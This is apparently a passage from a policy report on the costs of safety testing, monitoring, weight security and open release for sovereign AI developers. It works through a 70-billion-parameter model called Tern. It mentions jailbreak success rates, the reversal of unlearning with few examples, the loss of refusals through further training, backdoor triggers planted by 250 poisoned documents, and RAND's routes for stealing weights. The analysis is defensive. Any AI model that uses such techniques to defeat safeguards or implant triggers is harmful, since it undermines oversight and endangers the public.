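An uplift trial has to be fairly large to be useful. Heron's trial, with 50 volunteers in each group, measured an increase of 30 percentage points in the success rate. Allowing for chance, the true increase is probably between 12 and 48 points. If each group had only 10 volunteers, and 2 succeeded without the model and 5 with it, the measured increase would still be 30 points, but the likely range would run from a 10-point fall to a 70-point rise. The developer would have paid for a trial that couldn't show whether the model helped.

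If each of the 100 volunteers worked for 40 hours at an assumed $30 an hour, their pay would come to $120,000. The developer would also have to pay for the laboratory and the biologists.

A developer can't buy everything it needs to test a model for weapons risks. Knowledge of where real weapons programmes failed is partly classified, and a detailed set of test questions can be dangerous if it leaks. A government laboratory is a better place for both. Apertus's developers took this route when they gave Spiez Laboratory early access to the model.

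Even the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index had not run a trial on their selected flagship models, so requiring one for every regional model would be hard to justify.

### Filters and monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes 20% extra computing. At that rate, a service running on 100 chips would need 20 more, which would cost about $1.2 million a year at the South Korean ministry's estimate of chip rents. OpenAI's figure is for research models, and a simple chat filter may cost much less. Developers can also share filters, such as SEA-Guard for Southeast Asian languages.

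Under METR's template, the developer of a model at the biological threshold must check the identity of users who want advanced help and show that thousands of hours of attacks have found no universal jailbreak. At an assumed $100 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $300,000. Large companies also struggle to stop such attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

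A small developer can block advanced virology altogether, because few people need a national-language assistant for that and professional biologists can use another model. A general-purpose company would find such a block hard to accept. Anthropic's layered protections have to let legitimate research through, which is much harder than blocking the whole subject.

### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for rating how well model weights are protected against theft comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

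| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A reputable cloud provider, multifactor login, internal reviews |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside reviews, qualified staff always available |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, an elite outside attack team, two independent layers of security |
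| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, which are mostly ordinary good practice. A small developer can rent much of what these levels require from a cloud company.

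Level 3 also requires researchers to change how they work. A laboratory does not meet it if each researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a personal machine, however good the firewall is. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Spending more to defend against one of them does not make up for a gap in the defenses against another.

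Level 4 is beyond most small developers. Each attacker at this level can run more than 100 operations a year, and defenders need staff with experience of intelligence agencies. RAND reports an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which is more than the total budget of many sovereign projects.

Smaller models are also quicker to steal. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes. If hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 39 hours to copy the smaller model and 23 days to copy the larger. A small developer would therefore need a lower limit to have the same amount of time to detect the theft.

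In 2024, RAND judged level 5 impossible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. It is designed to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft calls for buildings shielded to keep signals from leaking out, and for chips with security features that manufacturers need years to develop. It is intended mainly for laboratories close to fully automating AI research, so most regional developers can leave it aside for now.

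IFP, an American think tank, argues that companies underinvest in security because they suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft. A government suffers more of that harm, which is a good reason for it to pay for security at a laboratory it already funds. But a state can also steal model weights itself, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against organisations on their own soil. A sovereign developer that plans only for foreign attackers would miss this danger.

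### Weights that anyone can download

Securing a model's weights no longer matters once the developer publishes them, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public model. The developer also cannot enforce filters or account bans on downloaded copies, or make users install later fixes.

Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe three approaches:

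- **Unlearning** trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. Other researchers have reversed it with fewer than 100 training examples.
- **Editing internal concepts** suppresses ideas such as violence in the model's internal activity. People with the skill to train the model further can often undo this too.
- **Filtering the training data** removes hazardous material before training, so that the model never learns it. The evidence suggests that this is harder to reverse.

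The difference makes sense because if 100 examples are enough to bring knowledge back, the model probably never lost it, whereas an attacker facing a filtered model has to supply the missing science. Filtering seems to work better against complex harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text. But developers can't find every dangerous document in a huge collection, and a user may be able to restore some of the missing ability by putting technical papers into the prompt. Bengio and colleagues call the safeguards for open models immature.

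Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can filter its pretraining data. Sarvam AI could do this, but Thailand's Typhoon team could not, because it built on Llama 3, whose pretraining data Meta had already chosen.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) named "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one of ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The committee wants stronger safeguards. It also found that the government lacks the legal powers to access models or halt their deployment. For open models, those powers would be useful only before release, because deployment cannot be halted afterwards.

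The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. A British rule on release would therefore bind a British public laboratory but not the companies whose open models worry the committee most. The rule could still affect those companies indirectly if public bodies refused to buy services built on untested models.

*Beyond the Binary*, another 2026 report, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. A developer with a worrying result might, for example, share the weights with vetted researchers and offer everyone else a hosted version.

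The case for open release is also strong. Bengio and colleagues list benefits for research, access, transparency and reproducibility. A hospital, for example, can run an open model without sending patients' records abroad. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that Chinese laboratories are already the default source of open weights worldwide, and proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage American alternatives. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants more American open models, but emphasises making them safer.

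The argument that somebody else will publish similar weights anyway holds for a developer whose model trails the best open one, as most sovereign models do, but not for the company in the lead. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, in July, leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. If that gap held for Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open model with similar skills would become available between January and April 2027. Withholding Astra's weights would then delay public access to those skills by months, long enough to repair many software flaws.

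### What developers can share

Government institutes can spread the cost of expert tests across many developers. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published a joint assessment of its cyberattack skills on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
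|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target, on ExploitBench's 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models. A score of 0 out of 41 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Even so, any laboratory considering building on Kimi K3 now has a measurement it would have struggled to produce alone.

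Countries can pool their testers as well. Chatham House, a London research institute, cites Southeast Asia's SEA-LION as an example of a region building a model collectively. The same countries could share a test team. Nine governments have already agreed on a method in the joint exercise led by Singapore.

A developer that adapts someone else's model can also reuse some of the original evaluation results. Capability results are a reasonable starting point, because a modest amount of further training in a new language is unlikely to make a model that is weak at biology strong at it. Refusal results do not carry over, because further training can remove refusals even when the data is harmless.

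### A public laboratory adapts a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a public laboratory takes an open model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on 50 billion tokens in the national language. It calls the result Tern and wants to offer a public chatbot and publish the weights.

The extra training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹), or 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is a third of 1% of the original training computation. Sixty-four chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in under four days. The run would cost about $40,000 at the Korean ministry's estimated rental price for chips. Paying the volunteers for one uplift trial would cost three times as much, so this laboratory can't run trials routinely.

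It can afford these tests:

1. **Refusals.** The laboratory gives the base model and Tern the same harmful requests, plain and disguised, in English and the national language. A native speaker who spends two minutes on each of 2,000 answers needs 67 hours to check them.
2. **Dangerous capabilities.** It removes the refusals from a copy of each model and compares the copies on biology and cyberattack. If each copy answered a different set of 300 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight percentage points. Using the same questions for both makes the comparison more precise.
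3. **Training data.** Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents can teach a model to misbehave when it meets a particular prompt. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up 0.0005% of Tern's data. Nobody will find them by reading samples, so the laboratory should prefer known sources and record where everything came from.
4. **The finished service.** If the chatbot can use tools or remember users, the laboratory attacks the whole system as well as the model.

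The laboratory can use METR's template, the base developer's capability results, a regional safety filter and a cloud company's security. It should ask a government institute for help if a score rises sharply.

The laboratory can't reliably remove dangerous knowledge that the base model already has, or find out whether someone planted a trigger in the original training data. After publishing Tern, it can't recall the model or see what people do with it.

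Suppose Tern answers 33% of laboratory troubleshooting questions, against 31% for the base model, but the success rate of disguised requests rises from 15% to 40%. The laboratory should fix the model's refusals before it opens the chatbot, for example by adding safety examples in the national language to the training data. Publishing the weights would still be defensible in terms of weapons risk, because an attacker can already download the base model and Tern adds little except fluency.

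The decision would be different if the laboratory had included a large archive of medical journals and the troubleshooting score had risen to 50%. Tern would then have a capability that the base model lacked, so the laboratory should keep the weights private until specialists have examined the model.

### One standard, rising duties or local rules

Applying one standard to every developer would stop attackers from seeking out the country with the weakest rules, which matters because models are easily downloaded across borders. But if the standard included an uplift trial and level 4 security, Tern's laboratory would have to spend many times the cost of training to protect a model that adds almost nothing to what is already public. The laboratory would probably give up, and its country would use a foreign model that nobody had tested in the national language.

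Duties that grow with capability, as in METR's template and *Beyond the Binary*, avoid that waste. Every developer would still have to make the cheap comparison with existing models, and would be tempted to test half-heartedly because a low score saves money. Occasional checks by a government institute would reduce that temptation.

Falling costs weaken exemptions based on developer size, just as they weaken compute thresholds. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, so a growing number of actors find it worth acquiring. A rule based on an AI model's capabilities would avoid this problem, but officials would have more developers to supervise.

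The case for local standards is based on differences in language, law and values. Chatham House finds that national values are an important motive for building sovereign models, and it would make little sense to build one for that reason and then judge its answers on religion or history by rules written in California. But governments can also use sovereign AI to automate repression, and a local standard could require a model to hide the truth from its users. The argument also doesn't extend to weapons. Countries can reasonably set their own rules for lawful speech while sharing thresholds for biological and cyberattack risks, as long as they test for those risks in their own languages.

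Export limits complicate any agreement on shared thresholds. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such events give states a strong reason to build their own AI, particularly if they come to depend on it for cyber defence. The UK House of Commons science committee drew a similar lesson in July, warning in a report that researchers could lose important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* quotes the committee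 as saying that the country "may not be able to count on its allies".

Few states can afford to match the leading developers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, released in 2023. Three years of growth at that rate would raise the cost to between $620 million and $3.3 billion. South Korea has $3.5 billion for its whole frontier programme. Chatham House considers fully homegrown AI unrealistic even for the UK.

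Most governments will therefore adapt open models, as Tern's laboratory did. Limits meant to restrict who has cyberattack skills could push more countries towards models that nobody can monitor or withdraw. This trend began before the limits. South Korea launched its national project a year earlier, and many countries also want economic growth or better services in their own languages. But the limits make it harder to persuade a government that withholding a strong open model is in its interest.

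Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access. The United States could offer it to countries whose developers test for severe risks before publishing weights. Those countries would have less need for a risky open model of their own, and their developers would have a practical reason to run the tests.
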